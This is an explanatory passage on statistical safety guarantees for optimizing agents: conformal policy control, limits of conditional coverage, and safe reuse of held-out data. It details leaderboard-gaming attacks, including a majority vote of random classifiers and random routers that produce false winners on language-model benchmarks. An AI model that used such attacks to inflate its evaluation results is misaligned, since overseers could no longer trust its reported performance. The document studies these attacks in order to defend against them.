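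### Why choosing the policy breaks the guarantee

The methods for new designs assume that the analyst fixes the policy, including how strongly it favours high predictions, before looking at the prediction sets. Fannjiang and colleagues recommend using the sets to choose that strength, so that predictions are high but not too uncertain. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that this kind of choice creates a new dependence on the data and invalidates the coverage guarantee.

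The optimizer's curse then applies to policies instead of actions. Suppose ten policies each cause harm 12% of the time, and the limit is 10%. A developer tests each on 100 separate cases and accepts any with at most ten harmful outcomes. Each policy has a 33% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 98%.

### Conformal Policy Control

Prinster and colleagues propose choosing the policy as part of calibration. Their method requires a safe policy, whose average harm is already within the limit, and an optimized policy, which may not be safe. It searches for a mixture of the two that is as close to the optimized policy as the data allow.

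The mixture depends on a cap, β. For each action, the method takes the smaller of the action's probability under the optimized policy and β times its probability under the safe policy. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. A very small β gives the safe policy and a large β gives the optimized one.

Suppose a delivery robot has three routes. The safe policy takes the main road 60% of the time, a side street 30% and a shortcut 10%. The optimized policy takes the main road 10% of the time, the side street 30% and the shortcut 60%. In 200 recorded deliveries under the safe policy, the robot damaged one parcel in 120 trips on the main road, three in 60 on the side street and four in 20 on the shortcut. The developer will accept damage to up to 10% of parcels.

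For each β, the method weights the recorded deliveries by their likelihood ratios. It also adds one imaginary delivery that has the largest possible weight and damages its parcel. The results are:

| Cap β | Main road | Side street | Shortcut | Cautious estimate of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 (safe policy) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 8.1% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 55% | 27% | 9.6% |
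| 2 | 17% | 50% | 33% | 10.8% |
| 6 (optimized policy) | 10% | 30% | 60% | 16.1% |

The search tries values of β from smallest to largest and stops at the first whose estimate exceeds the limit. It keeps the value before that, which here is 1.5. Without the imaginary delivery, the estimate at β = 2 would be 9.3%, and the search would have accepted that value.

The robot can then follow the mixture by *rejection sampling*. It draws a route from the optimized policy, but sometimes rejects it and draws again. With β at 1.5, it always accepts the main road and the side street, but accepts the shortcut only one time in four. This method also suits a language model, which has too many possible answers to list and rescale. If β is small, drawing from the safe policy and rejecting some of those actions is usually quicker.

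### Why ordinary risk control does not apply

*Conformal risk control* extends conformal prediction to limit the average of a bounded loss, such as the share of diseases that a diagnosis misses. The developer adjusts a setting that controls how cautious the system is. The loss must be *monotone*, meaning that a more cautious setting never increases it for any individual case. Widening an interval, for instance, never makes it miss more outcomes.

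The proof compares the developer's setting with one chosen by someone who already knew the new case's loss. That person could find a setting that keeps the average loss within the limit. The developer doesn't know the new case's loss, so they assume it is as large as possible and pick a setting at least as cautious. If the loss is monotone, meaning it never rises as the setting becomes more cautious, the developer's loss can be no higher than that person's.

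Some losses are not monotone. Suppose a medical chatbot makes a true claim with 60% confidence and a false one with 90%. Raising the confidence threshold for keeping claims from 50% to 80% increases the share of kept claims that are false from half to all. With policies the difficulty is more basic, because β changes how often the robot takes the shortcut, not how dangerous the shortcut is, so the average harm can rise or fall as β grows.

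Prinster and colleagues replace the monotone loss with two conditions. The first is smoothness, which means that a small change in the setting must have only a small effect. The cap guarantees this because raising β by 1% changes the probability of any action by at most about 1%. The second is stability, which means that replacing one calibration case should not change the chosen β much. The search runs from cautious to aggressive settings and requires every setting up to the chosen one to pass, so it can't skip past a failure to a later setting that passes by luck.

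These conditions give the following bound, where α is the limit, B is the largest possible loss and ε is the average relative change in β when one case is replaced:

average loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

If the limit is 10%, the largest loss is 1 and β changes by 5% on average, the bound is 14.5%. The theorem therefore allows an excess of 4.5 percentage points over the limit, although the abstract describes the method as "provably enforcing the user's declared risk tolerance". A developer who can bound the instability can compensate by setting a lower limit.

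The general form of risk control requires the extra conditions. Prinster and colleagues construct three loss functions for which, without smoothness, the cautious search has an average loss 1.5 times the limit.

The bound also assumes exact weights. In practice, the method treats data from several past policies as if they came from a single mixture, and it estimates the largest possible weight from a sample of actions, which could miss a rare action with a much larger weight.

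### The experiments

The first experiment tested the new form of risk control on medical answers, without changing a policy. The data were GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to about 4,850 questions, divided into separate claims. The method kept a claim only if the model's confidence in it reached a threshold, which was chosen to limit the share of false claims. The limits tested ranged from 0.5% to 10%. Across 25 random splits of the data, the average share of false claims stayed within every limit. The method also kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods, and often many more. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged which claims were false, by comparing them with reference answers, so the labels contain errors.

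In the second experiment, an agent chose which data to label in order to improve a predictor. It started with 48 examples and added ten, one at a time, favouring those it was most uncertain about. The researchers made unusual examples more likely to break an artificial constraint and set a limit of 20% on violations. The method kept violations within this limit on all three datasets (robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending). In some cases the predictor was also more accurate than without the limit, perhaps partly because the researchers added more noise to the labels of examples that broke the constraint.

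The third experiment most closely resembles an optimizer searching for designs. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial task that imitates protein design. Some pairs of neighbouring symbols made a sequence invalid. The researchers trained the model for 20 rounds to prefer high-scoring sequences. The share of invalid sequences quickly rose above 80% without control, but followed the chosen limit when control was applied.

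Limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the agent wasted fewer tests on invalid sequences. But a policy that may fail more than 60% of the time is useful only where failures do little harm. The experiment does not show that an agent can keep improving under the kind of limit a developer would set for serious harm.

In another experiment, with a limit of 40%, the researchers compared the method with a standard optimizer that learns its constraints. The standard optimizer exceeded the limit at all three settings they tried. The new method stayed well below the limit and found designs that were about as good or better.

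### What the guarantee requires

- **A safe starting policy.** Its true average harm must be within the limit. Prinster and colleagues note that any existing policy will do if its risk is acceptable, but a developer who knows little about what is safe can only set a loose limit.
- **Computable action probabilities.** The agent must be able to calculate how likely each policy is to take each action. If it has to estimate these probabilities, errors in the estimates weaken the guarantee.
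- **Overlap between the policies.** Each policy must sometimes take every action that the other takes. Mixing a little of the safe policy into the optimized one makes the optimized policy cover the safe policy's actions, but not the reverse. If the safe policy never takes an action, the cap gives that action a probability of zero, so the agent can't try it. If the safe policy takes it only rarely, the records may contain few examples.
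- **A stable environment.** The mix of situations and the consequences of actions must stay the same. If the robot moves to a city with rougher roads, the developer has to recalibrate.
- **A bounded loss.** The imaginary worst case needs a largest possible loss. For a catastrophe, that could be so large that the method never leaves the safe policy.

Strict limits also require a lot of data. Suppose the limit is 1%, the largest possible loss is 1 and the records contain no harm. If the largest weight is 10, the imaginary case alone exceeds the limit when there are fewer than about 990 recorded actions. If the largest weight is 1,000, as it can be for best-of-1,000, the method needs about 99,000 recorded actions.

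The guarantee also covers only one search towards one optimized policy. A developer who ran the search for 20 optimized policies and kept the one with the best result would again be selecting on the calibration data. Reusing the calibration set for one policy after another causes related problems.

Even when every condition holds, the method limits harm only on average, over situations and possible calibration sets. The delivery robot stays within its 10% limit even though its shortcut damages one parcel in five, because it takes safer routes more often. The average limit does not protect a customer whose parcel goes by the shortcut. Guaranteeing a limit for each situation requires further assumptions.

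## Why can no assumption-free method guarantee safety at every input?

A finite set of records cannot show what happens at inputs too rare to appear in it. A method that assumes nothing about the world has to allow for any outcome at those inputs, so it cannot give a useful guarantee at every input. An agent free to choose any action may choose one of those rare inputs. Useful guarantees become possible if the developer fixes the groups of interest in advance, assumes that outcomes change gradually, or limits how far the agent can depart from past behaviour.

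### Why an average over inputs is not enough

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. Ranges with 95% marginal coverage could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as these patients make up at most 5% of all patients and the ranges are right for everyone else. Conditional coverage would require a 95% chance of a correct range for every combination of age, history and symptoms.

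Suppose an agent has to pick one patient for the drug, and chooses the one whose range has the highest lower end. If the ranges for young patients are far too high, the agent always picks a young patient, and that patient's range is always wrong.

*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) restates conditional coverage in terms of covariate shifts, or *reweightings* of the inputs. Coverage at every input is equivalent to coverage under every reweighting. An unrestricted optimizer can produce any reweighting, including one that puts all the weight on a tiny region, so marginal coverage does not protect against this.

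### The impossibility theorem

A guarantee is *distribution-free* if it holds whatever the distribution of inputs and outcomes. Split conformal prediction has distribution-free marginal coverage. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that distribution-free conditional coverage is possible only with useless prediction sets. In the form that Barber and colleagues give, the theorem is:

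If a method's prediction sets contain the true value with probability at least 1 − α at almost every input, whatever the distribution, then under every distribution those sets have infinite average length at almost every input that individually has probability zero.

When inputs are continuous, such as speeds or angles, each exact value has probability zero, so the theorem applies to almost every input. The average is over the datasets the analyst might have drawn, and the theorem holds for datasets of any finite size.

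Vovk's version also applies to categorical outcomes. Suppose each outcome is either "safe" or "harmful" and the target coverage is 90%. At almost every input, the prediction set must then include "harmful" with probability at least 90%, even if nothing is harmful. An agent that acts only when the set excludes "harmful" would reject any given action at least 90% of the time. Vovk notes that a method could meet the requirement without using the data, by returning the set of all outcomes 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise.

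Marginal coverage also averages over possible calibration sets, but this is much less of a problem. Vovk's bound implies that, with 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, at least 95% of calibration sets give coverage of 86% or more, averaged over inputs. The shortfall shrinks as the calibration set grows.

### The proof

Suppose the input is a robot's speed, spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre per second, and the outcome is a profit or loss in dollars. The analyst has 1,000 records. Speeds between 0.500000 and 0.500001 have a probability of one in a million, so there is a 99.9% chance that no record falls in this range.

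Suppose that in one world the profit is always close to zero. A second world is identical except in the narrow range, where the profit is equally likely to be anywhere between −D and D. To have 90% coverage in that range, the prediction sets must contain 90% of the interval from −D to D on average, so their average length there is at least 1.8D.

The two worlds produce the same records unless a record falls in the narrow range, which happens 0.1% of the time. The method therefore returns the same sets in both worlds at least 99.9% of the time. In the first world, the average length at these speeds must be at least 1.8D − 0.002D, or about 1.8D. Since D can be any number, the average length cannot be finite. The same argument works for every other narrow range of speeds. More data would not help, because with a billion records the argument still works for a range a million times narrower.

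Vovk points out an exception for inputs that have a positive probability of occurring exactly. A robot with only three routes can collect many records of each and calibrate each one separately. But the argument above still applies to rare inputs. With a 90% target, the average length is infinite for any input with less than a 90% chance of appearing in the data. With 1,000 records, that means any input less common than about one in 430. Most long texts are far rarer, so the exception is little help to an agent choosing among them.

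### Asking only about typical outcomes

*Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (Medarametla and Candès, 2021) shows that predicting only the median outcome at a given input, instead of the outcome itself, gains little, even when coverage only has to hold on average over inputs. If a method's intervals contain the median with probability 90% under every distribution, they must also contain the outcome itself with probability at least 90%. The intervals therefore can't shrink towards a single point as the data grow.

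Without assumptions, no method can give a useful confidence interval even for the overall mean, because an outcome too rare to appear in the data could be large enough to change the mean. A known limit on the largest possible harm removes this particular problem.

### Ignoring very small regions

A natural compromise requires coverage of 1 − α only on regions of inputs with probability at least δ. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the doctor's ranges would have to be right at least 90% of the time in every group that makes up at least 0.1% of patients, however anyone defines the group.

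Barber and colleagues show that marginal coverage of 1 − αδ guarantees a miss rate of at most α in every region of probability at least δ. The total probability of a miss is at most αδ, so even if all the misses fall in one region of probability δ, the miss rate there is at most αδ/δ = α.

In the example, this means 99.99% marginal coverage. Split conformal prediction then needs at least 9,999 calibration cases to give a finite interval. With exactly 9,999, the margin is the largest error in the calibration set.

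The table shows how the margin around a prediction widens as the regions to be covered get smaller. The last two columns give the margin on each side when data are plentiful, for standard normal errors and for heavy-tailed errors from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Smallest region δ | Marginal coverage needed | Fewest calibration cases | Margin, normal errors | Margin, heavy-tailed errors |
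|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 99 | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 999 | 3.3 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 99.99% | 9,999 | 3.9 | 28 |
| 0.000001 | 99.99999% | 9,999,999 | 5.3 | 280 |

Barber and colleagues then prove that no method can do much better when inputs are continuous. No input appears twice in such data, so a few extreme outcomes can't show whether such outcomes occur in a random 0.1% of cases or always occur at certain inputs, scattered over the whole range, with a total probability of 0.1%. In the second case, those inputs form a region where the method has to cover 90% of outcomes. Because the two cases look the same, the method must cover 90% of the most extreme 0.1% of outcomes in both, which requires 99.99% coverage overall.

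The exact bound leaves room for a small saving. Let L(p) be the shortest average length that someone who knew the true distribution could achieve with marginal coverage p. The average length of the method's sets is at least the smallest value, for c between 0 and 1, of:

(1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ)

Setting c = 1 gives the simple method. With a smaller c, the method sometimes returns an empty set and otherwise returns a wider one. With normal errors, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the best c makes the sets only about 1% shorter on average.

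### Groups and reweightings fixed in advance

*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists several weaker definitions of conditional coverage that partly get around the impossibility theorem. The simplest applies to groups of cases chosen in advance, with each group calibrated separately. Vovk tried this on 4,601 emails, with a target error rate of 5%. Ordinary conformal prediction was wrong for 9.1% of spam and 3.6% of genuine email, averaged over eight runs. Calibrating spam and genuine email separately brought both rates close to 5%.

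Gibbs and colleagues allow overlapping groups, such as patients under 25 and patients with diabetes. The analyst lists features of the input, such as membership of each group. The method then fits a margin of error that is a weighted sum of these features, using *quantile regression*, which estimates a chosen percentile of the errors. The fit includes the new case with each possible outcome in turn, so the method treats the new case like the old ones. The resulting prediction sets have at least the target coverage in every listed group and under every reweighting of the inputs that is itself a weighted sum of the features.

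If errors are continuous, coverage in a group exceeds the target by at most the number of groups divided by the product of n + 1 and the group's probability, where n is the number of calibration cases. With 20 groups and 10,000 calibration cases, the excess is at most 2 percentage points for a group that contains 10% of cases. But if there are more features than calibration cases, the method always returns every possible outcome. For infinite families of reweightings, Gibbs and colleagues can estimate the coverage their method achieves but cannot guarantee that it meets the target.

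Another option is to guarantee coverage within every region of a simple shape. Barber and colleagues consider all balls of probability at least δ, which would correspond to groups of similar patients. The difficulty depends on the *VC dimension* of the shapes, which is the size of the largest set of points from which the shapes can pick out every possible subset. The VC dimension of balls is one more than the number of input variables. Their method gives nearly the narrowest intervals of its type if the VC dimension is below a constant times δn/(ln n)². With a million calibration cases and δ = 0.001, that expression is only about 5 before multiplying by the constant. If the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2, no method with this guarantee for all exchangeable data can beat the bound above.

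All these guarantees still hold only on average within a group or region, so an agent that may choose any patient under 25 can pick one whose range is wrong.

### Outcomes that change gradually

The theorem's proof used a world where outcomes change completely within a tiny range of speeds. Lei and Wasserman rule this out by assuming that the distribution of outcomes changes gradually with the input. They divide the input space into small cubes and calibrate separately in each. As the amount of data grows, the cubes shrink and coverage approaches the target at every input.

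The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of input variables. Dividing each of six variables into ten intervals gives a million cubes, and a finite 90% interval in every cube then requires at least nine million cases. Lei and Wasserman measure the gap between prediction sets and the ideal sets that someone who knew the distribution would use. Under one of their smoothness conditions, halving this gap takes about 16 times as much data with one input variable and about 8,000 times as much with ten, ignoring logarithmic factors. They prove that no method can improve on this rate under their assumptions, and say that their own method is unsuitable for problems with many variables.

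Coverage at each input also only approaches the target. To know how close it is for a particular dataset, a developer would need to know how quickly outcomes can change.

### Limiting the number of bad neighbourhoods

*Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) allows poor coverage in some parts of the input space instead of assuming smoothness. The analyst decides how to draw a random neighbourhood, such as the inputs close to a random point, and each neighbourhood has its own miss rate. A limit of 10% on the average miss rate would allow a 100% miss rate in one neighbourhood in ten.

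Lee and Ren instead limit the average squared miss rate to α², which gives high rates more weight. With α = 0.1, the prediction sets can miss every time in at most 1% of neighbourhoods, and can have a miss rate of 20% or more in at most 25%. To estimate the squared rate, the method draws a neighbourhood for each pair of calibration cases and checks whether the prediction sets miss both outcomes, giving more weight to pairs that lie inside the neighbourhood. Using cubes instead of squares would reduce the 25% to 12.5%, but the method would need groups of three nearby cases.

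This is a much better guarantee for a patient who arrives at random. An optimizer could still settle in the worst 1% of neighbourhoods.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem limits what anyone can prove from data alone. It does not imply that an agent will choose badly, or that its predictor is wrong anywhere. A guarantee at every input therefore requires some assumption about the world, and how plausible that assumption is depends on the task. A robot's stopping distance probably does not jump when its speed rises by a millionth of a metre per second. But a program can fail on one particular date, and a robot arm that just clears a shelf may hit it if it moves a millimetre lower.

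A structured model can give informative predictions at every input. Vovk notes that this is possible if outcomes are a linear function of the inputs plus normal noise. The guarantee then depends on the model being right, and checking overall coverage may not reveal that the model is wrong. For example, Lei and Wasserman used a textbook linear model to predict the fuel economy of about 400 cars from their horsepower. Its 90% intervals had roughly the right coverage overall, but were too wide for cars with little horsepower and too narrow for powerful ones.

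The theorem still allows guarantees for an agent whose choices are limited in a known way. If no action is more than 1,000 times as likely under the agent's policy as in the calibration data, 99.99% marginal coverage implies at least 90% coverage of the agent's choices, by the likelihood-ratio bound. Best-of-1,000 meets this condition and Conformal Policy Control enforces a similar cap, but gradient ascent has no such cap. When the exact selection rule is known, such as picking the best of 1,000 compounds, Jin and Ren's method can often give finite 90% intervals with about half as many calibration cases. Even with a cap, the developer must fix the predictor and the policy without using the calibration cases.

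## How many times can the same held-out data be reused?

If an analyst fixes every question in advance, the same held-out data can answer a huge number of them, because the data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. *Adaptive reuse*, in which later questions depend on earlier answers, can need far more data, because each answer reveals a little about the chance features of the sample. Adding noise to the answers or withholding most of them reduces the amount of data needed. These protections weaken when people compare systems on many criteria at once.

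### Questions fixed in advance

Suppose a host keeps n held-out cases, called a *holdout*, and an analyst asks for the accuracy of k classifiers on them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that one score is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). The probability that any of the k scores is off by that much is at most k times that bound. For every score to be within 2 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence, about 4,600 cases are enough for one classifier, 13,200 for 1,000 and 21,900 for a million.

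The highest score is also within 2 points, so the optimizer's curse can inflate it by at most that much. But this calculation assumes that the analyst chose all the classifiers before seeing any scores.

### How random guesses can score 71%

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that breaks this assumption only once. The holdout consists of yes-or-no questions, and the analyst proceeds as follows:

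1. Create k classifiers that answer at random.
2. Ask for each one's score on the holdout.
3. Keep those that scored above 50%.
4. Submit a new classifier that takes the majority vote of the ones kept.

Nothing here has any skill, so the vote is right on 50% of fresh cases. With a holdout of 10,000 cases, a random classifier's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and those above 50% average 50.4%. Each of them agrees with the holdout's answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The expected scores on the holdout are:

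| Random classifiers | Best single classifier | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 52.2% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 57.1% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 71.4% |

Picking the best of 10,000 random classifiers overstates its accuracy by 1.9 points. One more test on the same held-out data, based on the earlier results, overstates accuracy by 21.4 points.

The vote's false gain is roughly proportional to √(k/n), so the host needs data in proportion to k to keep the gain constant. With questions fixed in advance, the largest error is proportional only to √((log k)/n). *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) found that such attacks are harder when each case has many possible answers. With m equally likely answers, an attacker needs at least on the order of m times as many questions for the same false gain. The paper's best attack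 on ImageNet, an image benchmark with 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images, gained about 3 points from 5,000 questions.

### Why noisy answers help

Suppose the host adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points to every score. This noise is much larger than the 0.5-point differences between random classifiers, so the analyst keeps many unlucky ones. The vote of 10,000 then scores about 55% on the holdout instead of 71%. With noise this large, the false gain is proportional to √k/n, so the amount of data must grow with √k to keep the false gain constant. The analyst could ask about each classifier several times to average out the noise, but that leaves fewer questions for other classifiers and has no net benefit.

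*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proved that suitable noise protects against every way of choosing questions, not only this attack. The proof uses *differential privacy*, which means that changing any single record barely changes the probabilities of a procedure's answers. The analyst sees the holdout only through these answers, so the next question also barely depends on any one record, and the analyst can't fit it closely to the sample. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) strengthened the result, reducing the error to about k^(1/4)/√n.

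Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, proved that any method for answering k adaptive questions needs data that grows at least as fast as √k in the worst case. Going from 1,000 questions to a million therefore multiplies the data needed by about 32 with noisy answers, compared with 1,000 with exact answers.

Some special cases avoid this bound. If the analyst asks questions in r batches and adapts only between batches, a method by Dwork and colleagues needs data proportional to r × log k. They also give a method for when the number of possible records is limited. The data it needs grows only with a power of log k, but its running time is proportional to the number of possible records, which is about 10^30 for records with 100 yes-or-no attributes.

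### Thresholdout

An analyst who also has training data needs the holdout mainly to catch overfitting. *Thresholdout*, from Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, uses this to answer many more questions. The analyst can study the training set freely but reaches the holdout only through the algorithm, which handles each question as follows:

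1. Compute the answer on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, plus some random noise, return the training answer.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout answer plus noise, and deduct one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

In step 2, the analyst learns only that the two answers roughly agree, so the holdout gives away very little.

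The guarantee is that, with high probability, all answers are within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the budget runs out. The budget is the number of times the training answers can be wrong by more than half that tolerance before the guarantee ends. The amount of holdout data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of questions and, ignoring logarithmic factors, with the square root of the budget. The number of questions can therefore be exponential in the size of the holdout if few of them expose overfitting.

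The constants in the proof are too large for practical use. For 1,000 questions, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 70 million held-out cases. Dwork and colleagues used much less noise in their experiments than the proof requires.

One experiment used 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with a random label and 10,000 attributes unrelated to it. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on an ordinary holdout was over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the analyst no longer overfitted to the holdout, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points, the size of the threshold. When 20 of the attributes carried a weak signal, the analyst still found a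 good classifier using Thresholdout.

An agent that searches hard for high training scores would benefit less from Thresholdout, because more of its queries would use up the budget.

### The Ladder

Often the analyst only needs to know how good the best candidate so far is. In a machine-learning competition, a leaderboard shows each team's best score. Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* therefore reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Suppose the margin is 1 point and the best reported accuracy is 80%. If a submission scores 80.6% on the holdout, the Ladder still reports 80%. If it scores 81.4%, the Ladder reports 81%, because it rounds new scores to the nearest multiple of the margin.

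With a margin of 1 point, the reported score can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions there are. The analyst learns only which submissions improved the score and what score each of those received. This limits the number of possible histories, and so the number of different classifiers the analyst could submit. Blum and Hardt apply Hoeffding's inequality to all of those classifiers together, as if the analyst had fixed them in advance.

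Blum and Hardt prove that the reported score stays close to the true score of the best submission so far, with an error of at most about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). By their theorem, about 800,000 held-out cases keep the error within 4 percentage points after 1,000 submissions, with 95% confidence. For a million submissions, 1.25 million cases are enough. The guarantee does not cover the accuracy of submissions that don't beat the previous best.

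The majority-vote attack has little effect on the Ladder, because random classifiers rarely beat the best previous score. In a test with 4,000 held-out labels, a version of the Ladder that adjusts its own margin stayed within the error expected from chance. Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions using the Ladder. The ranking barely changed, so the Ladder did not distort the leaderboard, but that competition had little overfitting to prevent.

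In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) added noise to the Ladder's comparisons and to the scores it reports. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this reduced the error with n held-out cases from about n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4), or from 4.6 to 2.5 percentage points when n is 10,000. Both versions track a single best score, which a participant can get around by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

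Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts who respond only to clear improvements effectively follow the Ladder without meaning to. This may be one reason researchers have found little overfitting from ordinary use of popular benchmarks.

### When there are many ways to be best

People often compare AI systems on several criteria, such as helpfulness, safety and cost, and weigh them differently. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this weakens the Ladder's protection.

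Suppose three chatbots arrive in this order:

| Chatbot | Helpfulness | Safety | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 10 | 90 | 50 |

On a leaderboard with equal weights, C sets no record, so the Ladder reveals nothing about it. But if users can choose the weights, C ranks first for anyone who cares only about safety, and the leaderboard has to report its score.

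With more criteria, far more submissions can each become the best under some weighting of the criteria. The longest sequence in which every new submission becomes the best by a fixed margin grows exponentially with the number of criteria. An analyst can plan such a sequence in advance and assign a random classifier to each place. Because every submission is then the best under its own weighting, the leaderboard reveals how lucky each classifier was, and the analyst can again ask general adaptive questions.

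For any fixed number of criteria, the data needed still grows only with log k. But once there are on the order of log k criteria, it grows with √k again, even if the leaderboard names only an approximate winner and gives no score. If users can rank systems by one criterion at a time but can't combine criteria, the √k requirement returns only when there are on the order of k criteria.

Allouah and Duchi also extend the Ladder to this setting. Their *Frontier Ladder* stores a submission's scores, with added noise, only if the submission clearly improves on the previous best under at least one weighting of the criteria. The amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the number of criteria, so it is practical only for a few.

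### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi tested the problem on archived results from four public benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. They chose two language models that tended to fail on different questions and created thousands of *routers* that sent each question to one of the two at random. They then submitted the routers and took a majority vote of the promising ones, as in Blum and Hardt's attack.

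They compared two kinds of leaderboard. With *scalar* feedback, the attacker saw a router's overall score only if it set a new record. With *Pareto* feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on every criterion unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on one. The table gives the 90th percentile, across 250 trials, of the gap between the best published score and the best score on fresh questions. A false winner is a final router that came first on the reused questions but not on the fresh ones.

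| Benchmark | Gap in points, Pareto | Gap in points, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 | 3.9 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 8.4 | 4.1 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No final router came first on the fresh questions in any trial.

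The difference comes from how much each leaderboard revealed. On HELM Lite, Pareto feedback revealed the scores of about 13,000 random routers per trial, while scalar feedback almost never revealed any. The 2-point scalar gap on that benchmark must therefore be mostly sampling error, which probably accounts for part of the other gaps too.

Requiring a clear margin reduced false winners, but less with Pareto feedback than with scalar feedback. On HELM Capabilities, a half-point margin cut false winners to 66.8% with Pareto feedback and 8.4% with scalar feedback. Larger margins reduced them further but also began to hide real improvements.

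These were deliberate attacks, with up to 32,768 submissions. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the same problem occurs in ordinary model development. To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guided each new model and check its gains on fresh questions.

### Using one calibration set for many predictions

A conformal margin is also computed from held-out data. A developer usually has only one calibration set, so if it happens to be unrepresentative, it makes every later prediction worse.

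Balinsky and Balinsky (2025), in *When Can We Reuse a Calibration Set for Multiple Conformal Predictions?*, give a guarantee for the particular calibration set a developer has. They trained a network to sort small images into ten classes, then measured its error on each of 5,000 calibration images as one minus the probability it gave to the correct class. The average error was 0.158. By Hoeffding's inequality, they could be 98% confident that the true average was at most 0.178. If so, at least 80% of new images have an error below 0.89, because at most a fifth of the errors can be as large as five times the average. The prediction set for a new image therefore includes every class to which the network gives a probability of at least 11%.

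The guarantee is weak in this case because the network's first guess was right on 86% of test images, which is already above 80%. Ordinary split conformal prediction also allows this kind of reuse, since Vovk's bound limits how far coverage is likely to fall for a single calibration set.

Both guarantees can fail if an agent picks unusual cases or a developer keeps adjusting a policy until it passes on the same records.

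### Calibrating one stage after another

Some decisions are made in stages, and the later stages matter only for cases that pass the earlier ones. For example, a company might first set a shop's stock level, then set the level at the warehouse that supplies it, using only the records in which the shop's stock would have been enough. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection*, ask whether the company can use the same calibration records at both stages.

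The safe method uses fresh records at each stage. If each of two stages has a 90% target among the cases that reach it, then on average at least 81% of new cases pass both. This holds even if the company retrains its predictor between stages on the records it has already used.

Reusing the records can break the guarantee, even with a fixed predictor. Yang and colleagues give an example with 40 calibration cases and two stages, each meant to pass half the cases that reach it. The first stage passes low values, and the second passes the higher ones among those. The two stages together should pass 25% of cases, but the true rate is 10/41, or 24.4%. The gap arises because the case that set the first threshold stays in the sample and lies exactly on that threshold, where a new case would almost never fall. Dropping that case before the next stage restores the guarantee, provided the company fixed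 its predictors in advance.

Retraining the predictor on the reused records is much more dangerous, because the predictor can fit them almost perfectly, which makes their errors tiny. Suppose the company has 100 reused records and 99 fresh ones, and wants 90% coverage. Under the usual rule, it takes the 180th smallest of the 199 errors. In the worst case, the 100 reused errors are the smallest, so this is only the 80th smallest fresh error and coverage is 80%. To guarantee 90%, the company has to take the 190th smallest error, which in the worst case is the same error it would take using the fresh records alone.

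A process with many stages needs many fresh records. With ten stages and a 90% target at each, the company needs about 150 records to expect nine survivors at every stage, the minimum for a finite threshold. If its predictors were fixed in advance, it could reuse the same 25 records throughout. In Yang and colleagues' simulation of a ten-stage supply chain with 300 calibration records, 33 of 50 runs with retraining produced at least one infinite threshold. In their three-stage simulation with 1,000 records, the fresh-record method met its 81.8% target and cost 5.5% less than a cautious method that calibrates each stage separately on all the records. A company needs fewer records if it retrains less often, because consecutive stages can share one fresh set until the next retraining.

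## What happens when AI systems are improved against a small evaluation set?

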